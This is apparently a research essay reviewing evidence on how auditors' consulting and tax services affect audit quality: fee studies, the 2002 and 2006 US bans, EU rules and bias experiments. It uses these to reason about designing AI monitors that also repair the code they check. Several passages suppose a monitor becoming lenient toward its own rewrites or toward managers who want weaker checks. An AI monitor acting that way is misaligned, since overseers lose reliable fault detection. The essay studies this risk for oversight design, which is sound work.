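In a later and larger review, Quick and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without averaging the studies' results. Most studies find no significant effect on actual audit quality, but most studies of perceived quality find a negative one. Most British studies, however, link higher fees for other services to lower actual quality. Tax advice often has a neutral or even positive effect on both actual and perceived quality. Quick and colleagues conclude that bans on other services are hard to justify as a way to improve audits but can be justified as a way to reassure investors. Francis reviewed forty years of this research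 in *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?* (2006) and found "no smoking gun evidence" that other services cause audit failures. But he thought the harm to appearances might be more than a problem of perception, because companies that paid their auditors large fees for other work had lower share prices.

A company that needs a lot of consulting may have problems that would lower its share price whoever sold it the advice, and investors may be reacting to those problems. Frankel and colleagues found that high fees were associated with lower share values on the day companies disclosed them in 2001, but described the effect as economically small.

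### Why a null result is weak evidence

Several kinds of harm from other services could occur without appearing in these studies, so the studies don't show that those services are harmless.

Clients choose which services to buy. A company with chaotic records might ask its auditor to sort them out, which would make that service look harmful. A company with careful managers might buy tax advice, which would make the advice look beneficial. Researchers can control for size and debt but not for how careful the managers are. If the sample includes both kinds of company, the biases can also hide a real effect.

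Fees are a crude measure of what auditors did. £1 million might pay for one large project that ends in March or for a team that works beside the managers all year. The fee ratio is also flawed because it rises when the audit gets cheaper as well as when consulting grows. In 2001, companies with lower audit fees tended to have larger unusual accruals, so some of the apparent effect of consulting may have come from less thorough audits.

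Undetected errors don't show up in any of the proxies unless they distort the accounts enough to look odd. Suppose 10% of companies publish accounts with a serious error and a fifth of those errors later come to light, so that 2% of companies restate. If buying consulting from the auditor raises the share of faulty accounts to 12%, the restatement rate rises to 2.4%. In a study with 500 companies in each group, that is 12 restatements against 10, a gap that chance alone would often produce. If the auditor's closeness to managers also reduces the share of errors that later come to light from 20% to 17%, both groups restate at about 2%, and a study of any size would find almost no difference.

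The studies also measure only the net effect of two changes, in what auditors find and in what they report. To separate them, Quick and colleagues recommend looking at the services a client buys the following year. Those services cannot have taught the auditor anything about this year's accounts, but the prospect of selling them may already make the auditor lenient. Causholli and colleagues tried this in 2014 with US data and found that companies that went on to buy more services had worse accruals before the 2002 law, but not after it. They found no effect on restatements or going-concern warnings. In Spain, Castillo-Merino and colleagues found more restatements where clients later bought more consulting, though not where they bought more tax advice. Both results suggest that the incentive to be lenient was real at some times and places, and that studies of current fees may miss it because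 the auditor was also learning from the services.

Journals may distort the record too, because editors generally prefer significant results. The true effect may therefore be even smaller than the published average. But Francis suspects that in this case leading journals printed null results they would normally have turned down. According to a passage that Habib quotes, the accounting establishment disliked the findings of Frankel and colleagues, and some academics were sympathetic to publishing papers that refuted them.

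The older studies also describe a market that has largely disappeared. In 2001, other services made up about half of the average company's payments to its auditor. Audit Analytics' *Nineteen Year Review of Audit and Non Audit Fee Trends* put the share at 17.7% of total fees in 2020. A null result from recent years is therefore weak evidence about the effect of larger fees for other services.

### Offices that lose sight of the audit

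All the studies so far look at what a client buys from its own auditor. Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer looked at the office that does the audit. According to *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* (Roddel, 2020), they examined 29,502 observations of US companies from 2005 to 2015 and measured how much of each local office's income from audit clients came from other services. Clients of offices that earned a larger share of this income from other services restated their accounts more often, even when those clients bought little consulting themselves. The decline in audit quality appeared once other services reached about a quarter of the office's fees from its audit clients.

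The usual worry about independence can't easily explain the result, because an auditor has no consulting fee to protect at a client that buys no consulting. The researchers call it a distraction effect, in which partners put their time and ambition into the growing consulting business and audit quality falls. This is the closest evidence from accounting for the fear that companies selling AI monitors will neglect detection if customers pay them for repair. But it applies to a company's staff and budget, and we can't learn from fee data whether training one model to repair makes it worse at finding faults.

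Pressure on audit fees might also cause both the less thorough audits and the interest in consulting. Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* summarises an earlier study by Beardsley, Lassila and Omer of 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013. The study found that offices turned to other services when their audit fees fell, and that restatements then rose. The distraction effect is clearer in some measures of audit quality than others. Offices with more consulting had more restatements and scored worse on a measure of the risk of misstated accounts, but their clients' accruals and forecast results were no different.

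In *Do consulting services affect audit quality?*, Fedyk, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) found what looks like the opposite. They used employment records covering about 86% of staff at large US accounting firms to count the consultants in each office. A one-standard-deviation increase in consultants' share of the staff was associated with a fall of 2.7 percentage points in restatements. The effect was strongest where consultants had skills that auditors lack, such as technical or industry knowledge. In interviews, 15 audit partners estimated that they drew on consultants in 60% to 80% of audits.

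The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Beardsley and colleagues measured how much an office earned from selling other services to its audit clients. Fedyk and colleagues measured who was available to help, and a consultant can advise an audit team without selling the client anything. An audit firm might benefit from having consultants and still suffer when its partners concentrate on selling the consultants' time. This suggests that the skill an AI monitor needs for repair could also help it check, even if it never repairs anything.

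### Testing for knowledge spillover

Researchers have looked for spillover from other services to audits since Simunic's 1984 paper. *Further evidence on knowledge spillover* (Krishnan and Yu, 2011) still described the evidence as "mixed and elusive". One reason is that most studies looked for spillover in audit fees. A fee is hours multiplied by the hourly rate, so it can fall because the auditor works faster or because the auditor offers a discount to win consulting work.

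South Korean records include audit hours. Yu, Yun and Zang (2026), in *Non-audit services and knowledge spillover*, found that companies with a higher share of fees for other services had audits that took fewer hours and cost less, while the price per hour did not change significantly. The reduction in hours was larger when the other services were close to auditing, and also when the auditor was new to the client. The larger reduction for new auditors fits the learning curve in DeAngelo's model, since they have the most to learn and so gain the most from a second source of knowledge.

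The unchanged price per hour suggests that clients received most of the saving, so the spillover did not give auditors much more to lose by reporting an error. The price finding is less certain than the fall in hours, because an earlier version of the study, *Non-Audit Services and Knowledge Spillover*, which covered 2003 to 2019, reported lower prices per hour. The earlier version also found that clients who bought other services were less likely to change auditor, which might reflect satisfaction or the kind of closeness that worries regulators.

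The auditors may have needed fewer hours because they knew more, or they may have checked less. Yu and colleagues examined several proxies for audit quality and found no sign that other services harmed it, either directly or through the shorter hours. But these kinds of proxy miss undetected errors, so the finding is good evidence that other services make audits cheaper, weaker evidence that the audits stay as good, and no evidence that auditors find more errors.

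*Non-Audit Services and Knowledge Spillovers*, a 2012 study from New Zealand, used the delay between the end of the financial year and the audit report instead of hours. It found shorter delays where clients paid more for other services, with no loss of audit quality, but only if the same city office did both jobs. Knowledge did not pass easily even between offices of one firm. A short delay can also mean that the auditor and the managers had few disagreements, which is not always a good sign.

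### Services that resemble repair

Most of this research measures what an auditor might lose financially by reporting an error, using the fee ratio, the client's share of the audit firm's revenue or next year's fees. The results therefore apply only to monitors with similar rewards. Penalties can offset the incentive to protect fees. Duh and colleagues found signs of leniency in Taiwan in 2003 but not in 2004, after regulators had suspended the auditors in a major scandal.

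Only a few studies bear on repair, because they cover services in which the audit firm built or corrected something it later had to check. Their results are mixed. Kinney and colleagues found that restatements were no more common when auditors had designed a client's financial computer system, even though those auditors later relied on its figures. Koh and colleagues, using fees that US companies disclosed from 1978 to 1980, found better accruals where auditors sold computer services. Prawitt and colleagues linked internal audit work by the outside auditor to a lower risk of misleading accounts.

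Insurance is a counterexample. Insurers must estimate how much to set aside for future claims, and some buy help with the estimate from their own auditor. A 2014 study by Gaver and Paterson, included in the review by Quick and colleagues, associated this help with poorer estimates. In tax, some studies found that auditors who gave advice went on to approve sounder tax figures, while others found larger errors in them. A computer system runs for years and anyone can compare its output with bank statements and invoices, but an estimate of future claims depends on judgement and may take years to prove wrong. That difference might explain why self-review did more harm in insurance, though nobody has tested this explanation across these studies. If the explanation is right, a monitor's rewrite would be safer when a program can test the result than when only the monitor's opinion supports it.

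Early British and Australian studies found that companies that paid higher consulting fees received clean audit opinions more often. The auditors may have been lenient, but Duh and colleagues note that the consultants may also have cleared up uncertainties and disagreements before the audit began. Outsiders would see the same clean opinion in either case. Several US studies likewise found that companies that bought more services from their auditors were less likely to report a material weakness in their financial controls.

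In 2015, De Simone and colleagues tried to determine why companies that bought tax services from their auditors reported fewer weaknesses in their controls. According to Quick and colleagues, De Simone's team concluded that the companies had improved their controls in time, and that the auditors had not lost their independence. This is the best outcome supporters of repair could hope for. But it came from fixing the procedures that produce the accounts, whereas a monitor that rewrites one faulty patch after another leaves the coding agent unchanged.

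## What happened when rules or firms changed

Companies choose which services to buy from their auditors, so comparing companies by the fees they pay can't separate the effect of those services from the reasons for buying them. When a regulator bans a service, companies have to stop buying it from their auditors whether or not their books are in order, and researchers can see whether the audits improve.

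Audits might have improved at that time anyway, so researchers usually compare companies that the ban affected with companies that it did not. This is called a difference-in-differences design. Suppose 10% of affected companies restated their accounts before a ban and 7% did so afterwards, while the rate at unaffected companies fell from 8% to 6%. The estimated effect of the ban, in percentage points, is

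(7 − 10) − (6 − 8) = −1.

Restatements fell by three points at the affected companies and by two at the comparison companies, so the ban's estimated effect is a one-point drop. The two groups can start at different rates, because subtracting one change from the other cancels any lasting difference between them, such as more careful managers. The estimate is wrong if the two rates would have changed by different amounts without the ban.

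### The 2002 ban

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, barred audit firms from selling eight kinds of service to the listed companies they audit. Lisic, Myers and colleagues (2014), in *Does Big 4 Consulting Impair Audit Quality?*, list them:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial computer systems
- valuations
- actuarial work, such as estimating an insurer's future claims
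- internal audit
- management and recruitment
- investment services
- legal and other expert work unrelated to the audit

The PCAOB can add others. With any of the first five, the auditor would be checking figures or controls that its own firm had helped produce.

Everything else remained legal, including most tax advice, but as Maksymov explains in *The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4*, the company's audit committee has to approve each service in advance. The committee is the group of directors who oversee the audit.

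*Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?* (Lisic, Myers and colleagues, 2018) compared the years before and after the Act. The researchers measured consulting for all customers as a share of each audit firm's total revenue. Before the Act, firms with a larger share did worse audits, and investors trusted those audits less. For the years after the Act, the researchers found no significant link between consulting share and either audit quality or investors' trust, and they calculated that any remaining effect would be small.

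This fits the view that consulting did harm when auditors sold it to the companies they audited, since most of the growth after 2002 came from other customers. But the Act also created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms and made many companies have their internal controls audited. The audit firm Andersen collapsed the same year, which showed its rivals that a failed audit could bring down a firm. These changes reached all large audit firms at about the same time, leaving no control group, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the ban from the effects of the other changes.

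The results after 2002 also depended on how the analysis was done. The 2014 paper was an early draft of the same study and covered only the four largest firms from 2003 to 2011. Firms with more consulting had fewer clients that went bankrupt without a warning and fewer with egregious errors in their accounts, but more clients with errors of any kind. Investors also reacted less to those clients' profit announcements, which is a sign of lower trust, but this result was no longer significant in the published version. Because the draft covered four firms over nine years, it had only 36 different values for the share of revenue from consulting, however many clients it included.

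### The 2006 limits on tax services

The PCAOB later restricted some of the tax work that Congress had left legal. *The PCAOB's 2006 Tax Service Restrictions and Earnings Management* (Notbohm, Guo and Valencia, 2025) describes the new rules, which the PCAOB announced in July 2005 and which took effect in October 2006. An auditor may no longer charge an audit client a fee that depends on the result, such as a percentage of the tax saved. It also may not sell the client aggressive tax schemes or do personal tax work for executives who oversee the client's financial reporting.

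The objections to aggressive tax schemes came up at a meeting the PCAOB held in 2004. Auditors often designed these schemes with little input from the client, told the client how to report them and then audited the result. If the tax authorities challenged a scheme, the client would probably need its auditor's help to defend it, which would make the auditor the client's advocate. The worry about executives was that one who liked the auditor's work on a personal tax return might give the audit committee too favourable a picture of the auditor.

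These rules are easier to study than the 2002 Act because they affected some companies much more than others. *Did the PCAOB's restrictions on auditors' tax services improve audit quality?* (Lennox, 2016) compared companies whose purchases of tax services from their auditors dropped sharply when the rules came in with companies whose purchases hardly changed. It found that errors in the accounts, errors specifically in the tax figures, and going-concern warnings did not change more in one group than in the other.

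Serious errors and going-concern warnings are rare, so Lennox could have missed a smaller improvement. Notbohm and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with four measures of how far managers had adjusted profits. Three used accruals, and the fourth was whether profit had risen by a suspiciously small amount. The sample was 20,043 company-years from 2002 to 2009, excluding financial years that overlapped the period between the rules' announcement and their start. The researchers counted a company as affected if the tax fees it paid its auditor fell by at least 75%, as they did for about 16% of the sample.

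All four measures improved after the rules took effect, but they improved by about as much at unaffected companies. Someone who had looked only at the affected companies would have mistaken a general trend for an effect of the rules. The result held when the researchers looked only at clients of the largest audit firms, raised the minimum tax fee to $100,000 and then to $500,000, or matched 655 affected companies with similar unaffected ones.

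Neither study had data on which companies had bought the banned services, so both used the fall in fees as a proxy. A company might also have cut its fees to reassure investors, or because it had finished a large tax project. If only a quarter of the companies counted as affected had bought a banned service, and the ban lowered those buyers' restatement rate by four percentage points, the average for the whole group would fall by only one point.

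Two of the three researchers had earlier tried to reduce this problem in *Audit quality effects of the PCAOB's 2006 tax service restrictions* (Notbohm and Valencia, 2021). The paper concentrated on companies that used one of the four largest audit firms and had been paying it at least $100,000 for tax services before those fees fell by 75% or more. Restatements became less common at these companies, and going-concern warnings more common, relative to other companies. They had also restated more often than others before the rules, as they would if the tax work had been harming their audits.

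The regulators' argument predicts the largest effect in this subgroup, and the improvement in restatements grew with the size of the earlier tax fees. Both make it less likely that the result is a chance finding from testing many subgroups. However, the improvement in warnings shrank as those fees rose, which is harder to explain. The 2025 study found no change in managers' adjustments to profit even in nearly the same subgroup, so the studies disagree mainly because they use different measures. The rules may have prevented some serious errors without affecting the more ordinary adjustments that accruals reflect.

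Carr, Aier and Cao (2021), in *Did PCAOB rules on ethics, independence, and tax services influence financial reporting*, studied companies' estimates of their income tax, the figures most closely related to the banned work. Companies have to record these estimates in their accounts before the final bill is known. They found that the overall quality of the estimates improved after companies made large cuts in the tax services they bought from their auditors in response to the rules. This is compatible with Lennox's finding of no change in tax errors, because an estimate can improve without having been bad enough to need a restatement.

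One would expect these results if tax advice by auditors had two opposing effects. Kinney and colleagues had found fewer restatements at companies that bought more tax services, possibly because the work taught auditors about the business. A ban would remove that benefit along with the self-review threat. The accounts as a whole might then change little, while the tax figures, where auditors had been checking the results of their own advice, would improve.

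### Europe's list and fee cap

The European Union went further in 2016 with Regulation 537/2014, which bars auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers from selling those clients most tax services, as well as bookkeeping, payroll work, valuations and the design of financial controls. Member states may allow some of the tax and valuation work if any effect on the accounts is immaterial. The ban on designing financial controls also covers the year before the audited one, because the auditor would otherwise still be testing its own design.

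The Regulation also caps the fees for services that remain legal. Once an auditor has sold such services to a client for three years in a row, it may charge no more for them than 70% of its average audit fee from that client over those years. If the audit costs €1 million a year, the limit is €700,000, or 41% of the total the company pays the auditor. The average US company would have been over this limit in 2001 but far below it by 2020.

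The list mainly addresses self-review, while the cap mainly addresses dependence on fees. For AI monitors, the equivalent of the list is a restriction on who writes the repair, which could matter even if the monitor has no reward at stake.

The effects of these European rules are hard to separate. The same Regulation also made companies change audit firms, normally at least every ten years. A new auditor is less attached to the managers but knows less about the business, so a change in audit quality after 2016 might come from the list, the cap or the new auditors.

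Companies that stopped using their auditors for tax advice saved less tax at first but recovered fairly quickly after hiring a new adviser, according to Accounting Today's *Avoiding tax services from audit firms proves initially costly for companies*. The article also described US regulators as unlikely to copy the European ban.

### The 2026 dispute over US rules

US regulators are instead reconsidering their existing rules. Kurt Hohl, chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in May 2026 that the PCAOB could revise or rescind its older independence rules. Some of those rules conflict with the SEC's newer ones. "They don't need their own rules," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026).

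Hohl denies that the aim is to weaken the rules, saying at a conference on June 4 that "nothing could be further from the truth" (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). His staff were updating the SEC's published answers to common questions, last revised about six years earlier. He also argued that the rules can leave a large multinational without a choice of auditor, because only a few firms are big enough to audit it and some of those may already be doing work that disqualifies them.

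In July, Hohl set out three steps: new answers from the SEC's staff, work with the PCAOB to bring its rules into line, and possible changes to the SEC's own rules. He said the SEC would not propose such changes before 2027, according to *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the auditors of US listed companies. The CAQ has since told the PCAOB that it supports a project on auditor independence.

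The Dig's *Auditor independence*, a newsletter article by a former consultant at KPMG, calls the review "opportunistic deregulation". It notes that Hohl and the chairman of the PCAOB are both retired partners of Ernst & Young, and that Hohl said in December 2025 that there were no plans to loosen the rules. Its most specific concern is that eliminating the PCAOB's rules would also eliminate the 2006 limits on tax work, and the largest firms might again sell such work to audit clients for contingent fees. The SEC also restricts contingent fees, but the PCAOB wrote its version to close loopholes, so it is unclear whether repeal would be enough to allow this.

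The average results from Lennox and from Notbohm and colleagues suggest that repealing the tax limits would do little harm at most companies. But if the 2021 finding is right, repeal would harm the large firms' clients that buy the most tax services, and it would make sales to those same clients the most attractive.

Part of the review concerns audit firms' partnerships with AI companies, which none of these studies measured. The firms now use these partnerships to sell software to their consulting clients, and The Dig argues that this creates a conflict when a firm also audits its partner. Hohl has said that AI complicates the rules on business relationships and that his office is still listening to the people affected.

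### When audit firms bought consultants

The 2002 Act let audit firms keep consulting for companies they did not audit. Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC had sold or spun off their consulting businesses between 2000 and 2002, while Deloitte had kept its own. These four firms, today's largest and known as the Big Four, then expanded their consulting, partly by buying smaller firms. In 2009 Deloitte bought the business that KPMG had spun off. By 2013 the Big Four were earning more from consulting than from audits and similar work.

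Regulators feared that leaders of the Big Four accounting firms would lose interest in auditing, and that auditors would start to think like consultants, whose job is to take the client's side. The firms replied that consultants bring expertise to audits. *The revival of large consulting practices at the Big 4* (Donelson, Ege and colleagues, 2020) tested both claims using the firms' purchases of 63 consulting firms between 2007 and 2015.

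After a purchase, the consultants usually moved into the buyer's local offices. The researchers focused on the audit office in the city where the consulting firm was headquartered, because the firm's leaders and largest group of consultants were probably there. The purchases happened in different years and cities, so the researchers could compare changes at these offices with changes elsewhere over the same period.

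The researchers divided the purchases by whether the consultants worked on enterprise resource planning, the software that many large companies use to run their orders, stock, payroll and accounts. Auditors rely on the records this software produces, so they treated these purchases as related to auditing and all others as unrelated. They measured audit quality by serious restatements, in which a company has to warn investors not to rely on accounts it has already published.

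After a related purchase, the office's audit clients became less likely to publish accounts that later needed such a restatement, but after an unrelated purchase they became more likely to. In a study that pooled all 63 purchases, the two effects would have partly offset each other, and buying consultants might have seemed to make little difference.

The Big Four chose which firms to buy, so the purchases were not a true experiment. They may have bought consultants in booming cities where audit staff were already overworked and audits might have got worse anyway. That would not easily explain why audits improved after the related purchases, unless those were in quieter cities.

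To learn what had happened inside the offices, the researchers interviewed 17 US audit partners and directors who had seen such purchases. According to a summary by Maksymov, one of the four researchers, the interviewees said that local office leaders had to help the new consultants settle in and sometimes asked audit partners to help the consultants win projects. They said partners then spent more time on client relationships and less on audits. This is close to the distraction effect that Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer proposed, and Imdieke worked on both studies.

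Sharing an office made it easier for auditors to ask consultants for help with subjects the consultants knew, such as data analysis or how the accounting software worked. The interviewees doubted that auditors got this help as often as they could, because consultants generally gain nothing by helping an audit team. Maksymov adds that remote work since the pandemic may have reduced the benefit of sharing an office.

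### Related skills and one's own repairs

Consultants who install and fix accounting software learn where errors enter a company's records. The study of acquisitions therefore supports the finding by Fedyk and colleagues that consultants' skills can improve audits, but only where those skills relate to the audit. Similarly, an AI monitor trained to fix unsafe database commands might become better at finding them. Training it to improve the tone of customer emails would probably not help, and would take developers' time away from detection.

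But the 2002 Act bars an audit firm from designing an audit client's financial systems, so these consultants had to gain most of their experience at companies that their new colleagues did not audit. The audit teams gained the skill without having to judge their own firm's repairs. In the tax case, by contrast, auditors checked figures that rested on their own firm's advice, and Carr and colleagues found that those figures improved when the auditors gave less advice.

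The two findings suggest that a monitor should know a lot about repairing the outputs it checks but should not be the only judge of its own rewrites. For example, a developer could train the monitor on thousands of old patches and their fixes. When the monitor found a flaw in a new patch, another model could write the correction and the monitor could check it. This would keep much of the benefit of related skills and avoid the clearest form of self-review.

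If one model monitors and another repairs, the monitor still needs to learn what the repair model has learned. Audit firms have to persuade busy consultants to share what they know, but an AI developer can add the repair model's fixes to the monitor's training data.

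## Experiments with human auditors

Studies of fees and bans can show whether audits got better or worse, but not why an auditor let something pass. In an experiment, researchers decide who advises the client, who pays and who checks, then give everyone the same doubtful accounts.

An auditor who also advises or repairs might become lenient for three reasons. The first is money, as in DeAngelo's model, where a happy client brings the auditor future profits. A fixed fee should remove this problem. The second is loyalty, which can lead an auditor to see things as the client does without gaining anything from it. Having the auditor work for someone other than the client should prevent this. The third is attachment to one's own work, which makes its faults harder to see or admit. This should not arise if the work is checked by someone who did none of it.

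### Judging one's own advice

Internal auditors check their company's controls, and managers also ask them how to improve those controls. Burt (2014) points out in *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors* that professional standards forbid internal auditors to design a control and then evaluate it. However, they may advise on one control and audit a similar one the same day.

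Researchers have studied this double role since the 1980s. *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors* (Plumlee, 1985) examined its effects on memory and bias. *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design?* (Church and Schneider, 1992) examined whether helping to design controls impairs an internal auditor's objectivity.

In *Do Consulting Services Performed by Internal Auditors Influence Their Subsequent Assessments*, Gramling, Schneider and Bhaskar (2018) asked internal auditors to decide whether a flaw in a company's financial controls was serious enough to count as a material weakness. Those in the role of an auditor who had earlier given consulting advice were less likely than the others to call the flaw a material weakness, but only when it was directly related to that advice.

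If the auditors had been lenient out of loyalty to managers, they should have been lenient about unrelated flaws too, so the result suggests that they were attached to their own work. But they may also have honestly believed that the control worked better after their advice.

Gramling and colleagues claim only "some evidence" for the effect. Their groups were fairly small, and small groups can differ widely by chance. If advice had no effect and half of all auditors would call a certain flaw a material weakness, two groups of 25 auditors would still differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in five. Many participants also failed the manipulation checks, which test whether people noticed the facts that differed between versions of the case.

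*The Effect Of Non-Audit Services On Independent Auditor Judgment* (Kizirian and Sargsyan, 2016) examines the working papers of 78 real audits that one office of a large firm carried out between 1996 and 1999. Auditors judged the risk of errors in revenue to be lower where their own firm had designed the client's financial computer system. Other consulting made no difference. Kizirian and Sargsyan consider this reasonable, because a better system produces fewer errors. But the same pattern would appear if auditors thought too highly of their colleagues' work.

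A repairing monitor presents the same difficulty. If it scores its rewritten patches higher than the originals, it may be biased, or the rewrites may be better. An engineer can find out which by testing the patches, or by comparing the monitor's scores with those of a model that did not write the patches.

Attachment can also make people more careful. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less likely to follow up red flags from data-analysis tests they had not helped develop. So auditors who build their own tests may take the red flags more seriously, even if those who give advice take flaws in that advice less seriously. The researchers also found a cheap intervention that made auditors follow up more red flags from other people's tests.

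### What auditors learn by doing the work

In *Do auditor-provided nonaudit services improve audit effectiveness?*, Joe and Vandervelde (2007) tested knowledge spillover directly. They gave auditors the working papers of a non-audit job, which contained signs that the client's audit would be riskier than usual. Some auditors completed the non-audit task themselves. Others only reviewed the papers, which the researchers attributed either to a colleague at the same firm or to a different audit firm. All then assessed the risks of the audit.

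The auditors who had done the task rated the audit as riskier, as the papers warranted. Those who had only read the papers showed no sign of recognizing the higher risk, even when they believed a colleague had written them. Joe and Vandervelde conclude that the audit benefits only if the same people do both jobs. This is a problem for the Cohen Commission's idea of passing such knowledge on to the audit partner.

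However, auditors in the experiment identified fewer signs of possible fraud when their own firm had supplied the other service than when a different firm had. Joe and Vandervelde suggest that auditors are less sceptical of clients their own firm has served. Doing the work taught auditors about one kind of risk, but their firm's involvement seems to have made them less alert to the risk of fraud.

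This casts some doubt on simply giving an AI monitor a log of another model's repairs to read. Training the monitor to produce those repairs itself is closer to what the successful auditors did. But people and models learn differently, and only a test on models can show whether the distinction matters for models.

### When consulting makes auditors agreeable

The experiments so far concern knowledge and judgement. In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality*, Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler (2018) asked whether auditors who also consult develop a habit of cooperating with managers and carry it into their audits.

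The researchers set up a small market in a laboratory. Participants acting as managers produced assets and sold them to buyers. The managers reported what the assets were worth and hired auditors to verify the reports. The researchers measured audit quality by the auditors' decisions about verification. An auditor in this market answers to both the manager, who does the hiring, and the buyer, who relies on the result.

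Kowaleski and colleagues compared three versions of the market:

- auditors did no consulting
- auditors also did consulting projects for the managers they audited
- auditors did consulting projects, but only for managers they did not audit

Consultants in the experiment do best by cooperating with the manager who hired them, because managers then hire them again. In the third version, the manager under audit is not a consulting client, so the auditor has no financial reason to be lenient. If audits still changed, the likely cause would be the habit of cooperating.

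The journal reviewed and accepted the design and the planned analysis before the experiment, so the researchers could not pick whichever comparison gave a striking result. In the planned analysis, audit quality did not differ between the three versions. It did vary more in the two versions with consulting.

The researchers then ran unplanned analyses to look for the reason. Consulting seemed to make auditors cooperate more with managers. Audit quality rose when managers preferred a high-quality audit and fell when they preferred a low-quality one.

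These opposite effects could produce the result of the planned analysis. Suppose auditors who do no consulting verify 70% of reports properly. If consulting raises this to 80% for managers who want good audits and lowers it to 60% for an equal number who don't, the average stays at 70% but the spread grows.

The finding about cooperation is more interesting than the null result but less certain, because it came from exploring the data after the experiment, and patterns found that way can be due to chance. If it is right, the effect of letting a monitor make repairs depends on who directs the monitor. A monitor that has learned to be accommodating would check harder for an engineer who wants to find every fault and less hard for a manager who wants to launch quickly.

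### Taking a side

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether merely working for one side biases a judgement. The first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms. Each read five cases that raised a question the accounting rules didn't clearly answer, such as whether a company should record revenue now or later. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the rest that they were working for an outside investor who was thinking of putting money into the company.

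Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is only 8 percentage points, but the auditors had no real client, no fee at stake and no need to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reasons to be on their guard, since they had all recently moved from Andersen, which had just collapsed, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

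Some participants said what the right accounting would be before judging the company's version, and others did so afterward. The order made no significant difference, which suggests that drafting a correction does not by itself change an auditor's verdict on the original. However, the experiment did not ask anyone to judge their own correction.

In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues separated the effect of pay from the effect of working for a side. They recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. Each agent first gave their side a valuation that both sides would see. Each agent then wrote a second valuation that only the experimenter would read, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the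 value that eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company.

The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. If the agents had only been exaggerating to help their clients, their private valuations should have been similar.

Some agents earned a fixed $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some depended on the client to award them up to $10 afterwards. The pay scheme made no significant difference to what they wrote in private, and agents on a fixed fee were biased too. But it did affect what they told their clients. Agents who hoped for a reward from the client endorsed the client's own valuation without changes 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for the others. The changes they suggested usually favoured the client even more.

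The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their private valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

The third experiment, with another 112 people, varied how well the agents knew their clients. Every agent received a fixed $9. Some agents chatted with their clients about home towns and hobbies before starting, some only exchanged papers with them, and some never met them. Private valuations again favoured the client's side, at $16.5 million on one side and $11.3 million on the other. Agents who never met their clients were less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. When asked about their own accuracy, 57% of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

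A fixed fee therefore doesn't reliably prevent bias. But the experiments with agents don't rule out an effect of money on private judgement, because the sums were tiny and each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents. They also don't separate loyalty from attachment to one's own work, because every agent had given partisan advice before writing a private valuation. Moore and colleagues suggest that people more easily recall arguments they have already made for one side. The auditors in the first experiment had given no earlier advice, so that experiment is clearer evidence of loyalty.

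They also suggest why money might do less harm to private beliefs than loyalty does. People who are paid to say something can tell themselves they did it for the money, while people without that excuse may find it easier to start believing what they said.

Other experiments with professionals give mixed results. *Auditor's dilemma*, from the Smith School of Business, describes a study in which Koch and Salterio gave 144 experienced German auditors a case that contained errors or difficult judgements. They encouraged the auditors to take the perspective of either the client or their own firm, and varied the kind of pressure the client applied. In one version, the client's managers asked the auditor to consider the audit adjustments in light of merger talks. According to Newswise, American auditors behaved much like the German ones. Salterio stressed that auditors identified with the client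 with "no money on the table". He said he had never met an auditor who wanted a bribe but had met many who identified with managers.

By contrast, *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity* found that external auditors could remain impartial. In two experiments, auditors advised either the buyer or the seller in a takeover and judged how likely it was that the company's inventory had become obsolete. Obsolete inventory lowers a company's value, which helps the buyer. External auditors gave similar answers whichever side they advised, but internal auditors judged obsolescence more likely when they advised the buyer.

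Internal auditors are not always lenient, though. Burt describes an experiment by Stefaniak and colleagues in which internal auditors could be stricter than external ones about a flaw in a company's controls. He contrasts it with Bedard and Graham's analysis of company records, in which internal auditors were typically more lenient. A 1989 study by Harrell and colleagues found that members of the internal auditors' professional body resisted threats to their objectivity, so professional identity may compete with loyalty to the employer.

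### Misplaced trust and pressure from colleagues

Bazerman and two colleagues argued in 1997 that the relationship between auditors and clients makes it "psychologically impossible" for auditors to stay objective. King (2000) thought they had overlooked auditors' ties to each other. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* tested whether those ties can offset auditors' ties to clients.

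In his game, a student playing the manager holds investors' money and chooses to steal about 48%, 70% or 88% of it. At the same time, another student, playing the auditor, guesses which share the manager will choose. The guess determines how thorough the audit is. The chance of catching the theft is 0.6 times the share the auditor expects the manager to steal, and the audit costs 76 times the square of that chance.

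| Theft the auditor expects | Chance of catching it | Cost of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 29% | 6.4 |
| 70% | 42% | 13.3 |
| 88% | 53% | 21.4 |

Trusting the manager makes the audit cheap, but an auditor who misses the theft has about a 27% chance of having to pay damages, which rise with the amount stolen. Auditors learn about the damages only at the end of the game, much as lawsuits against real auditors come years after the audit.

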